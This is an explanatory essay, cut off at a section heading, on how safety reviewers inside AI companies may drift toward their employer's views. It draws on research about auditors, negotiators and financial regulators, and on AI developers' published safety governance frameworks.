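# Belief drift among safety staff inside the organizations they are meant to check

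## What is belief drift, and which safety staff could it affect?

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ people to judge whether those systems are safe to release. These people are checkers, a term that here covers anyone, inside or outside an organization, who judges whether its work is safe, sound or lawful. Belief drift occurs when a checker's sincere beliefs gradually move toward the views of the organization under review and new evidence does not justify the change. A company could lose its check this way without anyone intending it and without the checker noticing.

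In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher joins an AI company in 2023 because its work worries her. She thinks nobody should release a model unless tests can rule out that it would help an amateur make a biological weapon. In 2026, the tests on a new model cannot rule that out. The company has added filters that block dangerous answers, and a team has spent some weeks trying to get around them. She reads the file, decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, and signs off on a release she would have opposed in 2023.

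### Five explanations of one signature

Her new opinion may be better than her old one because she has learned something true. In three years inside the company, she has seen how often the filters fail and how people actually try to misuse the models, and she has learned that some of her early fears rested on guesses.

Or she engaged in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one has reason to want, usually without noticing. She owns shares in the company, colleagues she likes have worked toward the launch date for months, and a refusal would make the next few weeks unpleasant. So she looks hard for a flaw in the test when a result alarms her but accepts reassuring results without the same scrutiny, though no single step is dishonest.

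Social identification means seeing oneself as a member of a group and adopting its outlook. It can happen to someone with no stake in the launch. The researcher has watched her colleagues stay late to work on safety problems and has come to think of the company as "we". She used to argue with people who said that it is better to have a careful company at the front of the field than a careless one. Now she assumes this is true, and critics who reject it seem to her badly informed.

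Or she may still think the release is a mistake but not say so, because she objected twice in her first year, lost both times, and is now saving her objections for something worse. This is self-silencing, which means keeping a dissenting belief but no longer stating it.

The last possibility is that her views stayed the same while her colleagues were replaced. In 2023 she was among the less worried members of a worried team. The others would have objected to a release like this one, and she would have gone along with them. They have since left. Selection and attrition is a change in a group's average belief caused by who joins and who leaves, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that on a team of ten, five people put the chance of serious harm from a release at 20% and five put it at 4%, for an average of 12%. If four of the worried five leave and the company replaces them with four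 people who think 4%, the average falls to 5.6%.

### Which of these count as belief drift

Only motivated reasoning and social identification count as belief drift. Self-silencing does not, because the checker's sincere belief has not changed, and neither do selection and attrition, because no individual's belief has changed. Learning is harder to separate from drift, since in both cases an honest person ends up closer to the company's view and can give reasons for it.

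One way to separate learning from drift is to compare the researcher with an imagined outsider who is equally able and starts out as worried as she was in 2023. The outsider sees everything she has seen but has no job, shares or friends at the company. The change of mind they share is learning, and any further change in the researcher is drift. If both start at 20% and the outsider falls to 12% while the researcher falls to 5%, eight points of her fall are learning and seven are drift. Real cases are probably also a mixture of the two.

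Nobody can run that comparison cleanly, because much of what an insider knows is confidential, and some of it is a feel for the systems that she could not write down. The outsider isn't neutral either, since people who have built a reputation on warning about AI have their own reasons to stay worried. So the definition covers what counts as drift, but not how to detect it.

Drift also differs from being wrong. If the company is right that the model is safe, a checker who has drifted will give the right answer. But her signature is no longer much evidence that the model is safe, because she would probably have signed even if it weren't.

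The five explanations need separating because a measure that works for one can be useless for another. If the researcher has learned something, her change of view is not a problem to fix, and replacing her with a newcomer would lose that knowledge. The sensible response is to show the evidence to more people. If she is silencing herself, she needs a safe way to speak. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides one under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Such a channel helps only people who still have doubts. If the cause is selection and attrition, the company needs to examine whom it hires and why worried people leave, because working on the beliefs of those who remain would not address either.

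### Independence of mind and independence in appearance

Financial auditors have faced a similar problem for much longer, and their profession distinguishes two kinds of independence. Independence of mind is the ability to reach a judgment unaffected by the interests of the party under review. Independence in appearance is the absence of ties that would make an informed outsider doubt the auditor's judgment. The *Code of Ethics* (2026) of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) requires accountants to identify, evaluate and address threats to their compliance with ethical principles, without waiting for an actual breach.

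A checker can have either kind of independence without the other. One who owns many of the company's shares may still judge impartially, while one with no financial tie may have absorbed the company's outlook through repeated social contact with its staff. Belief drift is a loss of independence of mind. Outsiders cannot observe that loss directly, so their rules mostly cover visible ties.

Anthropic, for example, requires that outside reviewers of its risk assessments have no financial interest in the company and no family relationship, romantic relationship or shared home with anyone who works there. It also wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid, and gives as a counterexample a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar firms. An employee who owns Anthropic shares would fail the financial condition.

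Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, wrote in his post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably quit or see the company's shares lose value. He still recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why he would take shares at all, when his job might include evaluating Claude's character and he could lose a lot of money if he found further training or deployment unsafe. The exchange is about appearance and one source of motivated reasoning. It does not show whether his judgment has changed, and giving up the shares would not have protected him from coming to identify with his colleagues.

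### Who the checkers are

Drift among these people matters because release decisions don't follow mechanically from test scores. When measurements don't settle a question, the answer depends on the beliefs of whoever is judging. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which governs how the developer of ChatGPT handles severe risks, the decision that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

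The Three Lines Model is a standard way in corporate governance to divide responsibility for managing and checking risks. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the first line as the people who make the product and have ultimate responsibility for managing its risks. The second line supports the first with expertise and also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of senior management that tells the board of directors whether the other two are doing their jobs. Most safety staff at AI companies fit the second line, though some also build safeguards whose strength the company then has to assess, which puts them partly in the first. According to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), medium-sized AI research labs usually had no internal audit team at that time.

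**Alignment and safeguards teams** do most of the daily safety work. Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Safeguards teams build and run the defences against misuse. According to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments, its platform safety teams write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models and how the models behave, and act against violations. The first version of the company's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, gave a separate Preparedness team the job of evaluating and forecasting severe risks. All of these people are employees. They rarely make the final decision on a release, but they choose which tests to run, how hard to push the model, and how to describe an ambiguous result.

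**Red teams** attack a system to find out how it fails. Google has an in-house red team, the Content Adversarial Red Team, which completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). A red team reports what it found, and others decide what to do about it. Google describes its overall work on responsible development as "fully embedded" with product development and research. The company presents this as a strength, and it may well be one, but it also means that the people who look for problems work close to the people who want to release products.

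**Internal advisory groups and review forums** assess the evidence and advise the decision-makers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. OpenAI commits the group to making its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, so its brief includes concern for the company's schedule. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, can do so without the group, and appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and the leadership may reappoint them. They are OpenAI staff, and the company did not publish their names when it issued the framework in April 2025, as the article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported.

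Other companies arrange this differently. At Anthropic, internal specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who serves as an internal check, then decides with the chief executive whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. At Google, a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet, advises on longer-term risks. Outsiders cannot easily tell who can stop what, because the governance section that Google DeepMind added to its framework in April 2026 is a single paragraph that names no body. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section "thin".

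**Board committees** are the furthest from the daily work. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from management and review management's decisions, which the board can reverse. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, no longer sits on it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on the company's legal obligations, describes it as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic's board and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of a Risk Report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. They must approve it themselves when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the same risk. Directors and trustees do not work alongside the research teams, so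 they are less likely to pick up the teams' outlook directly. But they depend on what those teams write, and if the people who wrote a report have drifted, the board gets an account shaped by that drift.

### Why companies keep checkers inside

Despite the risk, there is a strong case against leaving all of this to outsiders, and one reason is access. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that internal auditors have, at least by design, unrestricted access to a company's information, so they can look more deeply and more continuously than most outsiders. An outside evaluator usually sees what the company has agreed to show. Letting more outsiders read the code or the security logs would also make leaks more likely, and some of the leaked secrets would help people who want to steal a model.

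Another problem is that few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, or how such a test can mislead, and many of these experts work for the companies that build the models.

Insiders can also act faster than outside reviewers. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days, and they note that findings about a particular model go out of date quickly as people invent new ways to attack it. Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of a Risk Report to comment within 30 days, which is more than a quarter of the time between releases. An insider knows whom to ask and can raise a problem while the model is still in training, when it is easier to fix.

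In exchange, a company gives up some assurance of independence, and Gomez and colleagues accept that in-house arrangements may raise more doubts about independence than fully outsourced ones. Schuett, who favours internal audit for AI companies, warns that senior management can capture even an audit team, which formally reports to the board. The safety teams described above and advisory groups like OpenAI's report to management instead.

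## Can a checker with a conflict of interest still judge impartially in private?

Psychologists have given people a side to serve and then paid them to judge as if they had none. On average the participants failed, although the experiments were short and few of them used professionals. If the same is true of checkers who report to management, a conflict of interest would distort what they believe as well as what they say in meetings, and an anonymous reporting channel would not fully correct for it.

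### How a preference turns into a belief

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed decades of experiments and set out the account of the mechanism that most later work starts from. Kunda argues that people try to be rational, so they cannot simply believe what they like. They look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and the bias enters during that search.

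Belief drift starts when a checker prefers one answer. The safety researcher in the earlier example hopes the new model is safe enough to release, though she may never tell herself so.

The preference then affects what she remembers. In one experiment that Kunda describes, researchers led some students to think introversion was desirable and others to think extraversion was, then asked them all to recall their own past behaviour. Students led to value introversion recalled introverted episodes first, and recalled more of them. In the same way, the safety researcher might easily recall alarming test results that came to nothing and be slower to recall near misses, so the sample she remembers could be lopsided even if each memory is accurate.

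A preference can also change which rules of inference people use. In one puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green, and people estimate how likely this is. They typically ignore how common green cars are. Participants who were asked to answer as the lawyer for the green car company did use this information, and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. Kunda acknowledges that these participants may just have thought harder.

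A conflict of interest can also change the standard of proof a checker applies. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, use the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description of how people ask "Can I believe it?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe it?" about an unwelcome one. In a 1979 study, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read one piece of research finding that executions deter crime and another finding that they don't. Each side found more faults in the methods of the research it disagreed with. A careful reader should look for the faults they named, such as small samples and missing controls, but each side looked harder for them in the research it disliked.

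At the end, the person sincerely holds the belief and can defend it with the evidence she has collected. She doesn't see that she would have collected different evidence if she had wanted a different answer. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity."

People reach the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits", in Kunda's words. In one of her studies, readers with a reason to reject an article on caffeine still recognised which parts of its method were strong, and rated those parts only slightly lower than other readers did. So motivated reasoning should distort judgment most where the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in release decisions at AI companies.

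Wanting to be accurate helps against some errors, but the timing matters. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that Kunda cites, people who expected to justify their judgments made fewer mistakes if they knew this before they saw the information. Telling them after they had seen it, but before they gave their judgment, made no difference.

### The same evidence read from two sides

A series of experiments on a lawsuit shows the whole process. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages of evidence about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. They randomly assigned each student to be the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant. Before negotiating, the students guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and they earned money or course credit for guessing well. In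 the ordinary version of the experiment, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. The judge had awarded $30,560.

*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, a 1997 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, summarises the researchers' attempts to remove this self-serving bias. Paying participants for accurate predictions had no measurable effect, and neither did having them write an essay arguing for the other side. When the researchers explained the bias and tested whether participants understood it, participants came to expect it in their opponents but still thought themselves immune.

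When people read the evidence before learning which side they were on, the bias did shrink substantially, and almost every pair settled quickly. This fits Tetlock's result on timing, because in both cases the distortion seems to happen during reading. If the same is true of safety staff, an employee who first reads a test result as a member of the company cannot fully undo the distortion later by deciding to be fair.

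Listing the weaknesses in their own case also worked on people who already had a side. When Babcock and colleagues asked half the pairs to do this, the gap between plaintiffs and defendants fell to $4,676, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the instructions also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants the reverse, so some of the improvement may come from that hint.

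Later work supports the basic finding. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated a 1995 version of the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results. Stark and Milyavsky, who gave a simulated injury case to 468 students at twelve American law schools, treat the bias as established among lawyers and law students. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also report it in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

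### Three experiments with hired judges

Unlike plaintiffs and defendants, who have something to win, a checker has the job of giving an opinion. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied people in a position closer to the checker's.

Their first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a company pays $200 million for a loss-making football team whose debts exceed its assets by $12 million. It records the whole $212 million difference between the price and the team's net assets as goodwill, an asset it need not write down on a fixed schedule. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the others read that they were working for an outside investor considering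 putting money into the company.

Auditors who worked for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who worked for the investor. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the employer made no difference. Each auditor judged five cases, so the gap amounts to two extra approvals for every five auditors. The effect is modest, but it came from a few words on a page, and no auditor met a client, had to justify an opinion, or risked losing an account.

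These auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had audited the failed energy company Enron and shut down after a criminal conviction. The consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The experiment also asked the auditors for their own view of the correct figures. Those working for the company gave figures more favourable to it, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a reported p-value of .081 against the usual cut-off of .05. The reported test statistic would imply a p-value of about .046, but the reported averages and spreads fit .081 better, so it seems safest to treat the result as non-significant. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence about what auditors would approve than about what they thought was right.

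The experiment also can't show which group's judgments shifted. Moore and colleagues treat the investor as someone who wants the truth, but an investor may also want a suspicious reader, and some auditors may have been more suspicious to please the investor.

The second experiment separated public statements from private ones. Its 112 participants were mostly young adults recruited around two universities in Pittsburgh. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each, and all four read the same packet about a company for sale. The buyer and seller publicly stated what they thought the company was worth, their agents endorsed or corrected these figures, and then the buyer and seller negotiated a price.

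The experimenter also asked each agent for an impartial estimate of the company's value, in a report that no one else would see. Agents earned $3 if they came within $3 million of the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents privately put the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, even though they had all read identical documents and slanting the private estimate could only cost them money.

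The experiment paid some agents a flat $9, others $3 plus a share that depended on their client's result, and a third group $3 plus up to $10 in future business if the client chose to give it. Pay affected the public reports: agents hoping for future business gave an unconditional endorsement only 17% of the time, compared with about half in the other groups, and when they suggested changes they mostly urged the client to be more extreme. But pay had no significant effect on the private bias. Agents on the flat fee also privately leaned toward their client, though they gained nothing from the client's success.

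That null result is weak evidence. The 56 agents were spread over six combinations of role and pay, so each group had about nine people, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The sums at stake were also only a few dollars. The experiment shows that bias can arise without a financial stake, but it provides little evidence about how much bias a large stake would add, such as the shares many AI company employees hold.

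The agents recognized that their role had biased their private estimates, rating the bias 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, but they greatly underestimated its size. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimate by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by $0.13 million. Together, these amounts explain about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between the two groups' estimates. The agents could also bet on their own accuracy, and those whose estimates were closer to the experts' were no more likely to do so.

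The third experiment used another 112 people and the same company. Every agent received $9, but agents differed in how well they knew their clients. Some never met them, others sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and the rest first spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns, families and hobbies. Sellers' agents again gave higher private values than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their client leaned toward the client by $1.4 million and the other agents by $3.5 million, but the difference was not significant and could easily be chance in a sample this small.

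The experiment doesn't support the idea that friendliness adds to the bias, but it hardly tests the idea for colleagues, because a few minutes of small talk is a poor substitute for years of shared work. Finding out whether checkers come to identify with the people around them requires studies of real regulators and auditors.

### Did the agents believe their own figures?

Moore and colleagues raise the objection that the agents, who had already made a public recommendation, may have repeated a similar figure in the private report to look consistent, without believing it. The researchers answer that people routinely bring their beliefs into line with what they have said in public, and that working professionals would feel this pressure more than students do. If so, a safety team that defends a release in meetings and published reports will find it easier to believe its own defense afterwards.

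The agents had also seen their client's figure before giving their own, and people's estimates tend to stay close to any number they have just seen. The private estimates did follow the clients' public ones. But the two sides still differed after the analysis accounted for the clients' figures, so seeing those figures doesn't alone explain the difference.

Whether the bias is unconscious is harder to settle. The article in MIT Sloan Management Review argues that auditors cannot psychologically be objective when the client hires and pays them, and that their bias is unconscious. It cites participants who could not shed the bias even for money and who thought themselves immune to it. The agents in the later experiments admitted to some bias but corrected for too little of it. The claim that people correct too little for a bias they admit is more modest than the article's and better supported.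 It also leaves some hope that a checker can judge more impartially by assuming she is more biased than she feels.

In the 1970s, as Kunda recounts, psychologists pointed out that people might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed, not because they wished them to be true. Her reply relies on studies such as one in which people read an article on the dangers of caffeine to women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had the same prior beliefs about caffeine. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists among the field's open questions how to tell whether a measured bias comes from motivated reasoning or from some other process.

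Random assignment partly addresses this, since sellers' agents and buyers' agents had no reason to start with different beliefs. But it does not rule out a bias that arises without wanting one side to win. Someone who has spent half an hour thinking of reasons for a high price will have those reasons ready when she tries to judge impartially. That would explain the agents on a flat fee quite well. The distinction matters a lot in practice for a company's safety staff, because taking away their shares would remove a motive but leave them with the same job and the same reasons in mind.

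People's decisions with their own money provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examines how mid-level managers in securitization, the business of bundling mortgages into securities for sale to investors, handled their own homes in 2004–2006. On average, the managers neither sold before prices fell nor put off buying, and certain groups of them increased their exposure to housing especially aggressively. If they had known the loans were bad, as many people have since suspected, they should have been more careful with their own homes.

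This is better evidence of sincerity than a questionnaire, because a home is a far larger stake than $3. It suggests that the average manager believed in the market he helped to build. It doesn't show that the work produced the belief, since optimists about housing may have been more likely to take such jobs, and many people outside finance were optimistic too. The managers were also making the product, whereas a checker would have been reviewing it. Still, the study weakens the common assumption that insiders who fail to stop a danger must have seen it.

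### Small accommodations over several years

The experiments are all short, but belief drift is gradual by definition. The best-known attempt to connect these short-term findings to gradual drift is moral seduction theory, which Moore, Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2006 in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They argue that most professionals who give way to a conflict of interest never decide to. Pressures to slant their conclusions build up gradually, and they feel that each decision is justified when they make it.

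Their example is an auditor who has the same client for four years. In the first year the client uses an accounting practice that the rules barely permit, and the auditor accepts it. In the second the client goes slightly beyond the rules. Objecting now would cast doubt on her earlier decision, so she ignores it. In the third year she endorses a clear violation because refusing would mean admitting two years of errors, and she hopes the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year she and the client are hiding what they have done.

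The same process could begin in a safety team when it accepts a shortened test for one release. Insisting on the full test next time would imply that the first release was a mistake.

The theory also gives a reason why each step is easy to take. Refusing has immediate and certain consequences, such as a lost client and an unpleasant week with people the auditor sees every day. Going along risks a scandal that may never come and would hurt investors she has never met. Moore and Loewenstein make a related argument that self-interest acts quickly and without effort while professional duty takes deliberate thought, so a busy person is more likely to neglect the duty. Their evidence that being busy matters is indirect. In one study they cite, people memorising a seven-digit number chose cake over fruit salad more often than people memorising two digits.

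The experiments test some parts of this theory, but not the part that involves time. They support the claims that people read ambiguous evidence in favour of whoever they work for and that they underestimate how much they do so. The theory also holds that people accept a slanted proposal from someone else more readily than they would make one themselves. The experiment with auditors partly tested this, because half of them had to work out their own answer before ruling on the company's, but the order made no difference.

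These experiments don't test whether one accommodation leads to a larger one. That would require comparing a checker who had approved a series of growing deviations with one who saw only the last. The closest evidence is that the auditors' years of experience, five on average, had no effect on their answers. If a career in auditing gradually made auditors less independent, the more experienced ones should have approved more. This is weak evidence because the theory concerns a history with a particular client, and these auditors had none with the companies in the cases. Experience may also make auditors more cautious, which would hide a loss of independence.

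The example is no longer belief drift in its fourth year, because people who are covering something up know what they are covering up. The Enron case, which the theory is partly meant to explain, also fits drift imperfectly. Arthur Andersen had an internal watchdog, the Professional Standards Group, to hold the firm's auditors to high standards. According to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, the firm's most senior people overruled the group's recommendations on the Enron account. The group had kept its judgment on Enron but lacked the power to enforce it.

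### Disclosing the conflict

A common response to conflicts of interest is to require people to disclose them, so that others can allow for the bias. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and they recommended even higher figures when they had to disclose this than when they did not. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate.

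The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel it is acceptable to mislead a listener who has been warned. The experiment measured the advisers' advice, not their private estimates of the coins' value, so it shows a danger of disclosure rather than a cause of belief drift.

Disclosure has another weakness when the bias is sincere. A safety researcher can report that she owns shares in her company, but readers can correct for this only if they know how far the shares and the job have moved her opinion, which she is badly placed to judge. The agents in the company-sale experiment would have disclosed about an eighth of the real gap.

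## Do regulators and auditors come to identify with the organizations they oversee?

Studies of Dutch financial supervisors and of auditors suggest that some do identify with the organizations they oversee, and that those who identify more with an organization tend to be more lenient toward it. The links are modest, and most of this research compares different people at one point in time, so it cannot show that anyone's beliefs changed. It does at least cover people whose working relationships last for years.

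### Capture by interest and capture by outlook

The classic explanation of why regulators fail the public is based on their incentives rather than their beliefs. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that agencies tend to respond to the best-organized interest groups, above all the industry they regulate. A few large banks each have enough at stake in a banking rule to organize and lobby, while few of the millions of depositors will bother because each has only a little at stake. An industry can also reward an agency more directly, by paying the fees that fund it, supporting the legislators who oversee it, or offering its staff better-paid jobs. The result is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. An official could understand the risks and still side with the industry because she benefits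 from doing so.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar Kwak (2014) found this account incomplete. Kwak begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank over credit card late fees in 1992. During the case, Citibank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant the bank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where its card business was based. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for the bank.

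Officials could argue with some reason that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper, even though doing so looks like capture. Kwak thinks many regulators may have sincerely believed such arguments. He asks why regulators so widely accepted ideas that were so contested and so convenient for the banks they supervised.

Kwak's answer is cultural capture, which is regulatory capture that works through shared outlook, status and relationships rather than through money or jobs. Kwak points out that a regulator who has absorbed an industry's ideas will not switch sides for a better offer, as one acting out of self-interest would, and will have trouble saying where she got those ideas.

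The two kinds of capture can work together. A regulator who hopes for a job at a bank will feel more comfortable if she also believes free markets help ordinary people.

The book that contains Kwak's chapter defines capture as the product of the industry's "intent and action". An industry can set out to win its regulators' sympathy, but sympathy can also develop through ordinary meetings without the industry intending it.

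### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak describes three channels of influence, starting with group identity. People trust members of their own group more, even when the group means very little. In one study he cites, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other officers, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random.

It matters for regulation which group an official identifies with. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive there introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the institution's existing regulator, which kept staff on site. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often join because they want to protect the environment from industry.

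If identifying with developers causes drift, then how much a safety team working beside them drifts should depend on how its members see their job. A researcher who sees herself as the public's representative would probably examine a developer's reassurance as hard as a critic's warning, while one who sees herself as helping to build safe AI would probably trust the developer more.

Many safety researchers took the job because they worry about AI, which makes them seem similar to the environmental regulators. But Kwak also expects cultural capture to be stronger where overseers can share an industry's social purpose. An AI company that presents safety as its mission offers worried researchers such a purpose, and those who join for that reason then have to check the company.

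Status affects whose opinions people adopt, even when the status has little to do with the question. In one society that Kwak mentions, people listen more to great turtle hunters on public affairs than to others. American banks before the financial crisis had wealth, glamour and the support of Nobel laureates. When a bank proposed a new statistical model for calculating how much capital it needed, an official who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a method that famous economists endorsed.

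A safety team is therefore likely to defer most to the most celebrated researchers, on the questions it is least able to check. If a famous scientist says that a training run could not have produced some dangerous ability, the team may test the claim less than if a junior colleague had made it. Some of that deference is sensible, since the famous scientist often knows more. Deferring to her on matters outside her expertise, such as how much risk the public should accept, would be a better sign of cultural capture. Where safety researchers have the higher standing, they are likely to influence the other researchers instead.

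The third channel, relationships, works because people care what those around them think. Steve Randy Waldman, a blogger who attended a meeting with US Treasury officials in 2009, came away with more sympathy for them and wrote, "I have been corrupted, a little." Kwak, who attended a similar meeting, notes that the only material benefit was cookies. He also cites a study of supermarket cashiers, whose speed depended on which colleagues were directly behind them and could watch them work. The effect disappeared when the cashiers' shifts had little overlap with those colleagues' shifts.

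On this account, a safety researcher will find it hardest to object when the developers know the objection is hers and she will see them the next morning. Objecting should be easier if she can do it anonymously or works in another building.

This may not be belief drift. The cashiers changed their pace, but nobody knows whether they changed their minds about how fast a cashier should work. A researcher who softens her objections only when colleagues are watching is silencing herself. Years of doing so might change what she believes, but Kwak's evidence on relationships doesn't test that.

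### How far a regulator's failure is evidence of capture

Kwak's case is circumstantial. Experiments show that people respond to identity, status and relationships, and these influences could help explain how bank regulation turned out. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that this doesn't prove the connection, because regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes and data on the social ties between regulators and lobbyists are scarce. In the earlier chapter, he also credits elections, think tanks and academic finance with a role. He accepts that identity, status and relationships are permanent features of human contact, which makes it hard to blame them for a change in policy. He replies that they came to matter more because finance became more complex and much better paid.

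Other scholars think people blame capture too readily. In *Introduction*, which opens the same book, Carpenter and Moss write that after the financial crisis observers "seemed to find capture everywhere". In *The limits of regulatory capture*, Heims (2025) traced how British regulators made decisions about payment protection insurance, the product sold in one of the largest financial mis-selling scandals. She argues that capture is too easy an explanation for regulatory failure. The same caution applies to AI companies. If a safety team approves a model that later causes harm, the team's beliefs may have drifted, but it may also have lacked information or the power to refuse.

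One approach is to measure cultural capture directly instead of inferring it from bad outcomes. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review, groups the research under closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks, and proposes 33 behavioural indicators that could help an agency notice warning signs. But the review defines cultural capture as processes that "bias" regulators' beliefs, and counting meetings or shared phrases won't show whether a belief is biased.

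### What Dutch supervisors reported about themselves

*I just cannot get you out of my head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) is the most direct attempt to measure identification among regulators. It analysed anonymous questionnaires from 254 supervisors of financial firms in the Netherlands. They worked either at the central bank, which oversees the financial health of banks, insurers and pension funds, or at the agency that oversees how firms treat customers and behave in the market. On average, they had been supervisors for about six years and had previously worked in the financial sector for 4.9 years. Both researchers also held posts at the central bank.

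To measure social identification, supervisors rated their agreement with six questionnaire statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One was that criticism of the financial sector "feels like a personal insult", and another was that they usually say "we" when they talk about the sector. The average score was 3.2, below the midpoint of 4, so the typical supervisor did not identify with the sector. The average score for identification with their own profession was 4.5.

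The researchers could not link anonymous answers to personnel files, so they asked supervisors to rate their own work as their boss would. The statements they rated were general, such as whether the person adequately completes assigned duties. The table gives the main associations. Values in both columns can range from −1 to 1, and those in the second are adjusted for other answers, including how strongly people identified with their own agency.

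| Association | Simple correlation | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier years in the sector and identification with it | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Years as a supervisor and identification with the sector | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Identification with the sector and rated performance | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Identification with the profession and rated performance | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The link between identification and earlier work in finance is statistically reliable but small. About 6.4 more years in the sector went with identification scores 0.18 points higher on the seven-point scale. People who already liked finance may have stayed in it longer, so the link doesn't show that the work produced the attachment.

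The link between identification with the sector and self-rated performance is less certain. The simple correlation is close to zero, and a negative relationship appears only after adjusting for identification with the profession. Supervisors who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession, and those who identified with their profession rated themselves higher, which nearly offsets the negative relationship in the simple correlation. Among supervisors with the same level of professional identification, each extra point of identification with the sector is associated with a self-rating about 0.12 of a point lower on the seven-point scale. Adjusting for professional identification may be right, but the finding depends on that choice.

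Performance is also a poor measure of leniency. Veltrop and de Haan write that supervisors who came from the industry are more lenient, but their questionnaire did not measure leniency. A lenient supervisor might get an excellent rating from a boss who shares her outlook. If a whole agency had drifted toward the industry's views, the change might not show up in this measure at all.

### Which part of the pathway a professional identity weakens

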